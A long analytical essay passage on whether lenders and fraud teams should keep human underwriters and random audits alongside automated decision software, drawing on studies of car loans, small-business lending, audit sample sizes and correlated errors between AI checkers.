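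Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the software's higher profit. The first is that people have trouble weighing many risk factors at once. This lender's guidelines had underwriters sort borrowers into a few tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the software put the same factors into an equation fitted to past loans. The second is that the underwriters had a conflict of interest. Several lenders bid for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win had a reason to set the price too low. The software charged about 0.44 percentage points more. Some of its extra profit therefore came from removing a bad incentive, and the lender might have gained part of that profit by rewarding its underwriters differently.

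The profit figure is partly a forecast, because about 85% of the loans had not reached the end of their original term. That probably matters little, since Jansen and colleagues found a similar gain, around 2.5 cents per dollar invested, on the loans that had. More seriously, the data cover only loans the company made, so they can't show whether people or software turned away more applicants who would have repaid. The experiment also didn't test an underwriter who could see the software's answer.

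Removing human underwriters can also remove their prejudices. In the research summary *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University and three co-authors report that human evaluators at a small-loan company favoured women, and that even algorithms designed without any attention to fairness reduced that bias.

The car lender's experiment took place in a stable economy. In a 2021 talk, Jansen and colleagues listed the loss of human expertise as a risk of full automation.

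### Car loans before and after the pandemic

In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied what happened when the economy changed suddenly. The data cover 4.45 million American new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022 and record whether a person or software approved each one. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while people still decided more than half of the loans at Nissan's finance company.

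Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumps, because comparing all automated loans with all human-approved ones would be misleading. Lenders tend to use software for the safer applicants. At Nissan, the automated share rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it rises by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. A borrower who scores 721 is nearly identical to one who scores 719 but is more likely to have been approved by software alone. If defaults also jump at the cut-off, software is the likely cause.

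Khoei found no significant difference between the two methods near these cut-offs before the pandemic, but automated loans did worse afterwards. A separate comparison of whole lenders found that those using only software lost ground to those using both software and people.

| Relative rise in defaults after the pandemic began (percentage points) | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
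|---|---|---|---|
| Automated loans against human-approved loans, near the cut-offs | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Fully automated lenders against mixed lenders | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Khoei's explanation is that the software kept lending as before, while human underwriters lent less against the value of each car. Underwriters could also guess that relief programmes had temporarily inflated credit scores, and that workers in some industries were about to lose their jobs. In the comparison of whole lenders, defaults rose most among borrowers with low credit scores, the group with whom software had the greatest advantage in the calmer years that Jansen studied.

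The gap near the cut-offs narrowed in the third year. Khoei infers that lenders had retrained their models on newer data, but did not observe the models.

### Why the pandemic figures may be too large

The estimates near the cut-offs magnify small differences. With other factors held constant, crossing a cut-off after the pandemic began raised the chance of automation by only 5.6 percentage points. The method essentially divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation to estimate automation's effect. A 9.1-point effect therefore corresponds to a jump in defaults of about half a point, and a jump of that size from any other cause would produce the same estimate.

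A general fall in defaults could have produced the reported effect even if the software had made no mistakes. Khoei's averages imply that the share of loans near the cut-offs defaulting within 24 months dropped from about 2.1% before the pandemic to about 0.6% after it began, presumably because relief programmes helped borrowers avoid default. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of borrowers below the cut-offs defaulted and 1.8% of those above, a gap of 0.7 points. If defaults then fell by the same proportion on both sides, the gap would shrink to about 0.2 points, and borrowers above the cut-offs would seem to have worsened by half a point relative to those below. Dividing that half point by 5.6% gives about 9 points, almost exactly the reported effect.

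Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but uses the same adjustment before and after the pandemic began, which may not remove the problem. Letting the adjustment differ between the two periods would show how much of the effect remains.

The comparison of whole lenders has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of mixed lenders' loans defaulted within 12 months, compared with 0.4% at fully automated lenders. If relief programmes had halved both rates, the difference would have shrunk by about one percentage point, close to the 1.2 points in the table. Here Khoei does let the effects of credit score and income change over time, so some of the 1.2 points may well be a real effect.

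The results also changed between drafts. The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans made up to September 2020. There, software had done better than people before the pandemic and ended up 1.8 points worse at 36 months, a swing of 6.3 points. The September draft, which covers a longer period and 179,968 loans, puts the swing at 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 26. In both drafts software got worse relative to people, which is plausible, but the 14.3-point estimate is too uncertain for a lender to base staffing plans on.

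### Whether lenders turned back to people

Lenders had a reason to send more loans to underwriters if underwriters were coping better than software. Khoei reports that mixed lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of their volume back to people, and attributes this to a shortage of underwriters. Existing underwriters were already busy, and new ones need a long time to develop judgement and learn a lender's policies. Mortgage lenders also struggled to add staff during the pandemic, according to work by Fuster and colleagues that Khoei cites.

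The shortage is believable, but the 2.6-point figure is doubtful. It measures the change in the automated share at fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones, and it is negative. Since the fully automated lenders had no underwriters to turn to, this suggests that mixed lenders automated more. Near the Nissan and Volkswagen cut-offs, Khoei's averages imply the automated share rose from about 28% to about 41%. These lenders may not have moved any work back to people.

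A lender that distrusts its model and has no underwriters to take over can also stop lending. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz found that online small-business lenders cut back or halted lending in March 2020 because their models had become unreliable. Stopping avoids bad loans but also gives up good ones, and that loss doesn't show up in default rates.

### What people add to the software's answer

Most lenders can use both a person and a program by having the person review what the program recommends. Three recent studies tested this arrangement.

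LendingClub, an American platform for loans between individuals, used software to set interest rates, then picked some borrowers for human verification, partly at random. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers ended up with higher rates, and the reviewers' increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the software's rate. Because a higher rate can itself push someone into default, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from the risk the reviewers had detected. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted real risk.

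Some verifications weren't random, and matching on recorded details can't rule out that the platform had other reasons to suspect some borrowers. Woo and colleagues also think that reviewers raised some rates out of caution. If so, some reliable borrowers paid more as a result. The study doesn't compare the benefit of review with the reviewers' wages.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to putting a monetary value on human underwriters. They studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues estimated what each of 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 would have earned on the AI's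 terms.

The officers added profit equal to 0.21% of the amount borrowed on average, or about 340 yuan on a loan of 160,000 yuan, before the officer's pay. But they made about 43% of the loans less profitable. Officers added more when they recorded information the AI could not easily get, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse with borrowers from their own home town, when they trailed colleagues in the number of loans approved, and at the busiest hours of the day. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue did more.

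The AI's profit in this study is hypothetical and assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Officers also approved loans 27% larger than the AI recommended, so part of their contribution may come from lending more. The study also doesn't show whether officers prevent bad loans, because the company pursues debtors through their relatives and the courts, and there were too few losses of principal to measure an effect.

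An earlier experiment covered trade credit, in which suppliers let customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others, according to Chen and colleagues' summary.

The third recent study suggests that people improve on an algorithm's decisions by disagreeing with it rarely and in the right cases. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators judged loan applications on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and decided again. Their final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gain came from a small number of corrections. Evaluators' objections were most likely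 to be right when the stated reasons for a recommendation contradicted each other. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, with no significant rise in risky approvals.

The gain from human review depends on what evaluators can see. In a related experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that evaluators brought defaults below the software's level when they had both extensive information and an explanation of the software's output. With only one of the two, they did not improve on the software.

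People can improve on software in ordinary conditions, but in the one study that put a figure on the profit, the gain was small, at 340 yuan a loan. A lender could easily decide that its underwriters are not worth keeping for that amount, but whether that is right depends on what they would be worth in a bad year.

### How rare a shock can be

Suppose a reserve of underwriters costs K a year and saves S in a year when the model fails. The reserve pays for itself on average if the model fails in at least one year out of every S/K.

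Suppose a lender keeps ten more underwriters than it normally needs, at $100,000 each, so K is $1 million. In a shock year, each decides 2,000 loans that the software would otherwise have approved, or 20,000 in all. The average loan in Khoei's data is $31,281. If the lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, each default costs it about $12,500. All of these inputs except the loan size are assumptions.

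| Defaults avoided per 100 loans | Saved in a shock year | The reserve pays if shocks come at least once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 million | 2.5 years |
| 2.6 | $6.5 million | 6.5 years |
| 14.3 | $35.8 million | 36 years |

The second and third rows use Khoei's 36-month estimates. If the largest estimate is right, a lender should keep the reserve even if it expects only one such shock in a generation. If underwriters prevent one default in 100, it should keep the reserve only if it expects a shock every two or three years. The decision therefore depends on whether Khoei's figures are right. If the 2.6-point estimate is genuine, it may even be too low for this purpose, because it compares whole lenders, and the mixed ones left about three-quarters of their loans to software. Most of the benefit would then come from the loans that people decided.

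If the ten underwriters spend half of their time in normal years on work that is worth its cost, the net cost of the reserve falls to $500,000, and the 6.5 years become 13. Regular casework also keeps them in practice.

The average loss also understates what a cautious lender should pay for human review. A failing model causes losses when the lender is probably also losing money elsewhere and finding it hard to borrow. Like a household that insures its home, the lender may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid the worst outcome.

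### Cheaper ways to prepare

The calculation assumes the model stays wrong for a year. If the lender could repair it in three months, the $6.5 million saving would fall to about $1.6 million, and the reserve would save more than it costs only if shocks came more than once every two years.

Newer software may well adapt that quickly. According to Khoei, lenders in the pandemic had to wait for borrowers to default before they could retrain their models. Software that processes news of factory closures, or detects that wages have stopped arriving in an applicant's bank account, would not have to wait. None of these studies tested such a system. Jansen's lender used a regression equation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* gives the journal's submission deadline for Wang and colleagues' experiment as December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch. But software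 that reacts quickly can also react to the wrong thing, and a lender would need some way to notice.

A few managers could also do much of what the underwriters reportedly did. If people outperformed software in the pandemic mainly by lending less against each car, a credit manager could have lowered the software's maximum loan-to-value ratio without hiring anybody. A blanket limit is cruder than individual judgement because it restricts borrowers with secure jobs, such as nurses, along with those whose jobs are at risk, such as airline stewards. But it costs very little, so a lender should compare keeping underwriters in reserve with this option rather than with doing nothing.

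A lender could also hire underwriters when it needs them. The Chinese company in Chen and colleagues' study did this. It used only AI to make lending decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, when new regulation capped its interest rates at 24% and competition for borrowers grew. It then recruited experienced officers from other institutions. Chen and colleagues excluded the first half-year from their analysis because the officers probably needed time to learn to work with the AI. The company could wait that long, but a lender whose model failed in March 2020 would have had to recruit during a lockdown, while its competitors were recruiting too.

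Underwriters' advantage may also shrink as applicants start to use AI. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes a trial in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the good borrowers. When it was 60–75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators put in less effort, refused more good borrowers and caught no more of the bad ones. A conversation or a bank statement may stay useful for longer than a written explanation.

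A reserve is therefore most justified at a lender that has risky borrowers, uses a model that learns only from defaults, and cannot hire quickly. Such a lender could reasonably adopt a floor that keeps a trained team working on real applications, even in years when the loss rule would send them very few. A lender with safe borrowers and short loans sees its mistakes within weeks, and might better spend the same $1 million on detecting them sooner.

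## Why some automated decisions must be checked at random

A lender that wants to catch its software's mistakes early has to know how often the software is wrong now, and much of that knowledge comes from reviewers. When a firm cuts review, it lets through errors that reviewers would have caught and loses track of its error rate. Its remaining evidence comes from an unrepresentative set of cases, and much of it arrives late.

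### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In machine learning, a label is the recorded correct answer for a case, such as whether a payment turned out to be fraudulent. Labels are selective when the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender can't learn whether the refusal was a mistake. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that software trained on such records learns only about the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. Testing has the same weakness because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the old system it would replace.

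Labels can also arrive late, and card payments have both problems. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system in which investigators phone the cardholders behind the few riskiest payments each day. Investigators learn of other frauds only when customers dispute a charge, often weeks later. After a set period the system counts every undisputed payment as genuine, including frauds that nobody noticed, and the next version of the software is trained on those records.

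Suppose a bank's customers make 100,000 card payments in June, of which 460 are fraudulent (invented figures). Investigators check the 1,000 riskiest payments and find 300 frauds. Customers dispute another 100 by the end of August, and nobody notices the other 60, which are mostly small. At the end of June, the bank knows that 30% of the riskiest payments were fraudulent, but it knows almost nothing about the other 99,000. By September, the recorded fraud rate among those 99,000 is 0.10%, but the true rate is 0.16%. If investigators had checked half as many payments, they would have confirmed fewer frauds in June, and a manager could have seen that as an improvement.

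Investigators could also phone a random sample of cardholders from the other 99,000. This would give the bank a rough but fair early estimate of fraud, including fraud that customers overlook. Random audits of refused loans are less informative. A second underwriter can judge whether a refusal was reasonable, but the lender can't learn whether such applicants would have repaid unless it grants a few of the loans anyway.

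### Automating only what recent audits support

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, makes random audits a condition of automating. The software gives each payment a fraud score. It approves payments below one cut-off, blocks those above another and leaves the rest to analysts. The firm sets a maximum error rate for each automatic action, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. Then, in each period, it does the following:

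1. It collects the random audits whose true outcomes have arrived.
2. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with those audits.
3. It adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since the audited payments took place.
4. It automates the widest range of scores for which the total stays within the limit, and sends everything else to analysts.

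If the firm has audited few payments in a group lately, people therefore decide the payments in that group, even when the software's confidence score is high.

The firm can't avoid the allowance in the third step. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores alone can never guarantee today's error rate. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning and identical scores today, yet every payment the software approves today could be genuine at the first bank and fraudulent at the second, because a gang there has learned to imitate ordinary customers. None of today's outcomes has arrived, so any procedure must give both banks the same answer, and if it lets them automate, it is wrong about the second. A firm therefore has to assume some limit on how fast its error rate can rise, and it can't check that assumption using the unlabelled payments.

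### How many audits a firm needs

Suppose an audit of n randomly chosen decisions finds no errors. If the true error rate were α, each decision would have a 1 − α chance of being correct, and all n would be correct with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The firm picks a small probability, δ, as the risk it will accept of a lucky sample. Setting (1 − α)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for n gives:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

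The firm rounds the result up. With δ at 5%, 149 clean audits support an error limit of 2%, and 2,995 support a limit of 0.1%.

A firm that makes 100,000 automated decisions a month and audits 1% of them does 1,000 audits. If the audits find no errors, they support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the error rate. Supporting a 2% limit takes about five days of error-free audits, while supporting a 0.1% limit takes three months. If each audit takes 40 minutes and reviewers are paid £30 an hour, the audits cost £20,000 a month.

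The number of decisions audited matters much more than the percentage. The hypothetical lender's software decides 850 applications a week, so a 1% audit covers eight or nine of them. At that pace, the lender would need four months of audits to support a 2% limit on the error rate and almost seven years to support a 0.1% limit.

Even these figures are optimistic. Software with a 0.6% error rate meets a 2% limit, yet it has a 59% chance of showing at least one error in 149 audits. A plan that tolerates one error needs 236 audits. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, the firm needs 186 clean audits instead of 149. Testing many cut-offs also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Deng divides δ among the tests. With 40 possible cut-offs for each of two actions, a δ of 5% shrinks to about 0.04% per test in the first period, and the firm needs 390 clean audits.

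### What old evidence does to the numbers

Under Deng's framework, audits of older decisions have to meet a stricter error limit. If the error rate can rise by at most L a month and the audited decisions are g months old on average, the audits have to support a limit of α − Lg, where α is the overall error limit.

If each outcome takes a month to arrive at the firm with 1,000 audits a month and a 0.1% limit, three months of audits are on average two months old, and four months of audits are two and a half months old.

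| Fastest assumed rise in the error rate (percentage points a month) | Clean audits needed | Months of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3,993 | 4 |
| 0.02 | More than the firm can collect | Never enough |

Waiting longer doesn't help in the last row, because each extra month adds 1,000 audits but makes the average audit half a month older. The firm would have to audit about 1,500 decisions a month or find a way to learn outcomes sooner. A loose limit makes the requirement much less sensitive. With a 2% limit, a rise of 0.02 points a month increases it only from 149 audits to 150.

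### Why fewer audits meant more work

Deng tested the framework on a public dataset of online payments. The test period contained 334,125 payments, of which 3.7% were fraudulent, and the limit on fraud among approved payments was 2%. Since the dataset already contained the outcomes, Deng simulated audits by revealing a random share of them after three days. Total human review includes the payments analysts decide and the audits of payments the software decides. Deng reports the totals, and the split below is calculated from them, assuming that automated payments are audited at the stated rate.

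| Audit rate | Total human review | Payments decided by analysts | Audits of automated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Cutting the audit rate from 10% to 5% reduced auditing by 4.7 points but increased analysts' decisions by 8.5 points. With fewer audits, the firm could no longer show that some medium-risk payments were within the limit, so analysts had to decide them. Raising the rate above 10% allowed only a little more automation and mostly used up analysts' time.

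The extra work arises only if the firm follows the rule. A firm that halves its audits but keeps automating the same payments cuts review by about four points, and it no longer knows whether it is within its limit. An efficiency target makes this tempting because nearly every audit confirms that the software was right.

On the first test day of one simulated run, the firm had 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments, 15 days old on average. They contained 85 frauds (1.28%), and the highest fraud rate consistent with that result was 1.906%. The software could therefore approve 2,777 payments that day. Analysts decided 490 payments and audited 308 of the approved ones. Later, 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) proved fraudulent.

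This calculation assumed that the fraud rate was not rising. If the firm had allowed for a rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, it could not have automated that range of scores. Across the whole test, allowing for a rise of 0.05 points a day cut the average share of automated payments from 84.4% to 5.4%.

So the firm's assumption about drift can matter more than its audits. In a separate simulation, Deng set the true error rate slightly above its limit. Ignoring drift led to wrongful automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the allowance for drift was correct. An allowance 50% larger than the true drift almost eliminated wrongful automation, but cut the average chance of approving safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

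These data give mixed evidence on whether fresh audits are worthwhile. Deng also tried a simpler policy that set the cut-offs once, from earlier audits, and did not change them. On European card payments with a 0.1% limit, that policy needed people to review 29.1% of payments, compared with 46.0% under the full framework, and fraud stayed far below the limit under both. But that dataset covers only two days, so the earlier audits had little time to become misleading. On the online payments, the full framework needed slightly less review than the simpler policy.

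The 10% optimum should not be copied either. With immediate outcomes, the lowest workload on two other datasets came at an audit rate of 20%. The simulated audits were always correct, whereas real auditors make mistakes. Deng also counted reviews without modelling queues or shifts. A team able to review 30% of the online payments would have had too much work on 8.8% of days, even though the average looked manageable. The limit is also based on the number of frauds, regardless of their value. Among the approved European payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

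### Random and targeted checks

Targeted checks catch more errors per hour than random ones, as in the earlier example with 100,000 decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's main benefits agency, uses software to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in 2024/25 the software was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

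But targeted checks can't measure the overall error rate. In the example, 10% of the most doubtful decisions were wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions, and a firm couldn't calculate the 2% from the 10% alone. If targeted checks began to find fewer errors, the firm couldn't tell whether the decisions had improved or the targeting had got worse.

DWP told a parliamentary committee that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests were fraudulent. It inferred the amount of fraud from its wider fraud statistics, and put it between £0m and £60m in 2024/25. A range that wide would make it hard to judge how much to spend on preventing the fraud.

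U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests were also targeted, since they covered only cases just short of an alert. A random audit can favour risky cases too, as long as every automated decision has a known chance of selection. Suppose a firm audits a random 10% of its riskier decisions and 1% of the rest. Each error found in the first group represents about 10 errors, and each one found in the second represents about 100. The firm can add these up to estimate the total, although the simple sample-size formula no longer applies. Most firms will want both random audits and targeted checks. The large purchasers of American mortgages already require lenders to review a random sample of loans.

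### Whether an AI checker could do the audit

A firm could have a second AI system check every automated decision for less than it pays people to check 1% of them. The second system would catch some errors that no person would otherwise see. Whether it could also replace the human audit depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

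p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that, of the applications that should be refused, lending software approves 10% and the checker would approve 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% get past both, so the checker catches 95% of the software's wrongful approvals. If the checker errs only where the software does, 5% get past both, and the checker catches half. At a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured in one comparison of models' answers, about 2.1% get past both.

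Buying the checker from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims accepted by both from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, including in each vendor's more advanced models.

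Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent. The items were unusually ambiguous and some of the models are now old, so a bank's figures could be much better, but the bank would have to measure them.

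Tracking how often two systems agree can't reveal all the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors can be detected without human labels if each model contradicts itself, for example by accepting both that an income is above £30,000 and that it is below. But if both models consistently give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the right one.

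A checker's raw count of errors is also misleading. Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of decisions, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. It will flag 3.8% of all decisions, almost four times the true error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that recovers the 1%. To apply it, the firm needs to know the 80% and the 3%, which it learns by having people judge a sample of cases.

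That sample may have to be large. If the firm estimates the 3% from 1,000 correct decisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%, so the corrected error rate could be anywhere from zero to above 2%. If people instead audited 1,000 random decisions and found ten errors, the firm could estimate the rate at between about 0.5% and 1.8% without using the checker. Lee and colleagues, however, identify conditions in which their method beats a human-only estimate.

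Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even when the two kinds of evidence are combined in the best possible way, a checker that is no more accurate than the system it checks can at most halve the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate of a given precision. A firm that needed 3,000 human audits would still need at least 1,500. The reduction can be larger if checking a decision is much easier than making it, or if the firm has enough data to train a specialised checker. Some fraud checks may qualify, such as comparing a payslip with an employer's records.

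People also have to keep auditing decisions after the firm first measures the checker's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model's output will hold for another's. A lender that upgrades its lending software would therefore need people to label a new random sample before it could trust the checker's figures.

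## Fixed minimums: the argument for them and the forms they take

A manager looking for savings can always make a case for fewer random audits. A fixed minimum takes the decision away from the manager whose budget would benefit. Whether the minimum does more good than harm depends on what it requires and who may change it.

### The argument for a floor

The argument has four premises:

1. The benefits of review are rare and late.
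2. Its costs are immediate.
3. Managers with an efficiency target will therefore cut review too far.
4. A firm that has lost its reviewers needs a long time to replace them.

If all four hold, a limit fixed in advance should do better than leaving the amount of review to managers' judgement each time.

Some benefits of review come quickly. A wrong payment to a supplier shows up the next day, and a manager who sees it and bears the cost doesn't need a floor. A firm can also bring late benefits forward by planting known errors or auditing at random, and let the manager decide on the evidence. That would work better than a floor as long as the firm kept measuring. But measurement is itself a form of review that costs money now and brings benefits later, and U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests when the results became inconvenient. This is a good reason to fix a minimum amount of measurement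 and leave much of the rest to discretion.

An economist might prefer to change the accounts rather than set a minimum level of staffing. The firm could charge each department now for the losses it expects from unreviewed errors. A manager who cut £3,600 of weekly underwriting would then face a £10,000 charge. This is a good remedy where the firm can estimate the charge, but that requires knowing the error rate, which comes from audits. The manager also has an incentive to argue for a lower estimate, and nobody can prove the manager wrong for two years.

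The evidence that managers cut review too far is not strong enough to support the argument for fixed minimums. It comes from one lending centre's records, a few studies of pay and workload, and two banks that prosecutors selected for their failures. Managers may also keep too much review, because they are more likely to be blamed for dropping a check shortly before a scandal than for keeping a useless one. The software company that doubled its output reviewed a much smaller share of its code and saw no measurable drop in quality. However, a fixed minimum restrains only managers who would otherwise go below it, so a low one does very little harm if most of them stay well above it.

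A floor wastes money when it blocks a cut that would have been right. Call the yearly waste in that case W, and the yearly loss that the floor prevents when it blocks a wrong cut D. If p is the chance that a cut below the floor would be wrong, the floor pays for itself on average when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or:

p > W / (W + D)

Suppose a lender must audit 20 decisions a week at £20 each, which costs about £21,000 a year, and that without the audits it would lose £190,000 to a fault it noticed too late. The floor is worth having if the chance that a cut would be wrong is above 10%. A floor of 500 reviews a week that prevented the same loss would cost £520,000 a year, and would be worth having only if that chance were above 73%. The argument therefore supports low floors much better than high ones.

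In some trades, reviewers take a long time to replace. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a paper on an AI system for reading cervical smears, names the supply of trained screeners as one of the main constraints on laboratories. A firm can still hire reviewers from its competitors, as the Chinese small-business lender did, but not if every lender's model fails in the same month.

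Even if all four premises hold, a fixed number can be wrong. A manager may know that this quarter's applicants are unusually safe, which nobody knew when the firm chose the number. ASCT (2012), a society of American smear screeners, objected that the federal limit on their daily workload predates automated screening. A sensible reply is to let someone without an efficiency target change the number, on a set date and using evidence collected beforehand. The manager can still present what they know, but can't act on it alone in the week the budget is due.

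### Required review as cover for bad software

A fixed minimum may also do harm when a firm obeys it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government software. Drawing on experiments in which people followed bad advice from software and overrode good advice, Green argues that if people can't catch the errors, requiring them to try leaves the danger in place but removes the main objection to adopting the software. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person overseeing the software, although senior officials chose it.

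In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, one of Green's examples, the state's supreme court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green replies that judges often use that discretion to override such scores in punitive and racially biased ways, and that if the court did not trust the program, it should have kept it out of sentencing until it improved. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

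A later experiment supports Green on the main point. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. According to the European Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025), participants were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, and the people overseeing the other AI did not make up the difference.

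*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to how firms and commentators talk. It uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to describe reassuring mentions of a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on the decision.

This is a serious objection to any floor made up of signatures. It has less force against a random audit if bad results have consequences, because an audit can show that the software is bad. Green would keep people involved, but would require an agency to publish evidence that the software suits the task and that people can oversee it, and then to obtain public approval before using it. A firm can adopt part of this by including in its floor an error rate at which it must repair or withdraw the software. Responding to a bad audit only by adding reviewers would repeat the mistake Green describes.

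### When people make good software worse

Requiring a person to sign off on decisions can make them worse if the software is the better judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. They measured the difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, to put results from different tasks on one scale. The combination did worse on average (−0.23), and slightly worse still on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27).

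The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, while adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

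| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI on it.

The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and read new studies, and by October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The combination did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across very different studies. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

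In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as under most sign-off rules. A lender whose software makes better decisions than its underwriters, like the American car lender that assigned applications at random, should expect a required minimum of such review to add errors. But an auditor who decides a case afterwards, without seeing the software's answer, can't make the original decision worse. The experiments also measured average performance, so they show little about how much reviewers help when a model fails.

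### The forms a floor can take

The simplest fixed minimum is a share of cases that people must review. The company that doubled its output of code could have required human review of at least 80% of changes, instead of letting the share fall to 68%. A firm can use the loss rule to set the minimum, by estimating how many cases would be worth reviewing in a bad year. But reviewers could reach 80% by approving changes without reading them, and if they can choose which cases to review, they will be tempted to choose the shortest.

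A minimum random audit, like the one the large buyers of American mortgages require, removes that choice. The number of audits depends on the error limit the firm wants to support. A limit of 2%, for example, requires 149 audits that find no errors. The audits can still miss errors if the auditor looks at the software's answer and simply agrees with it.

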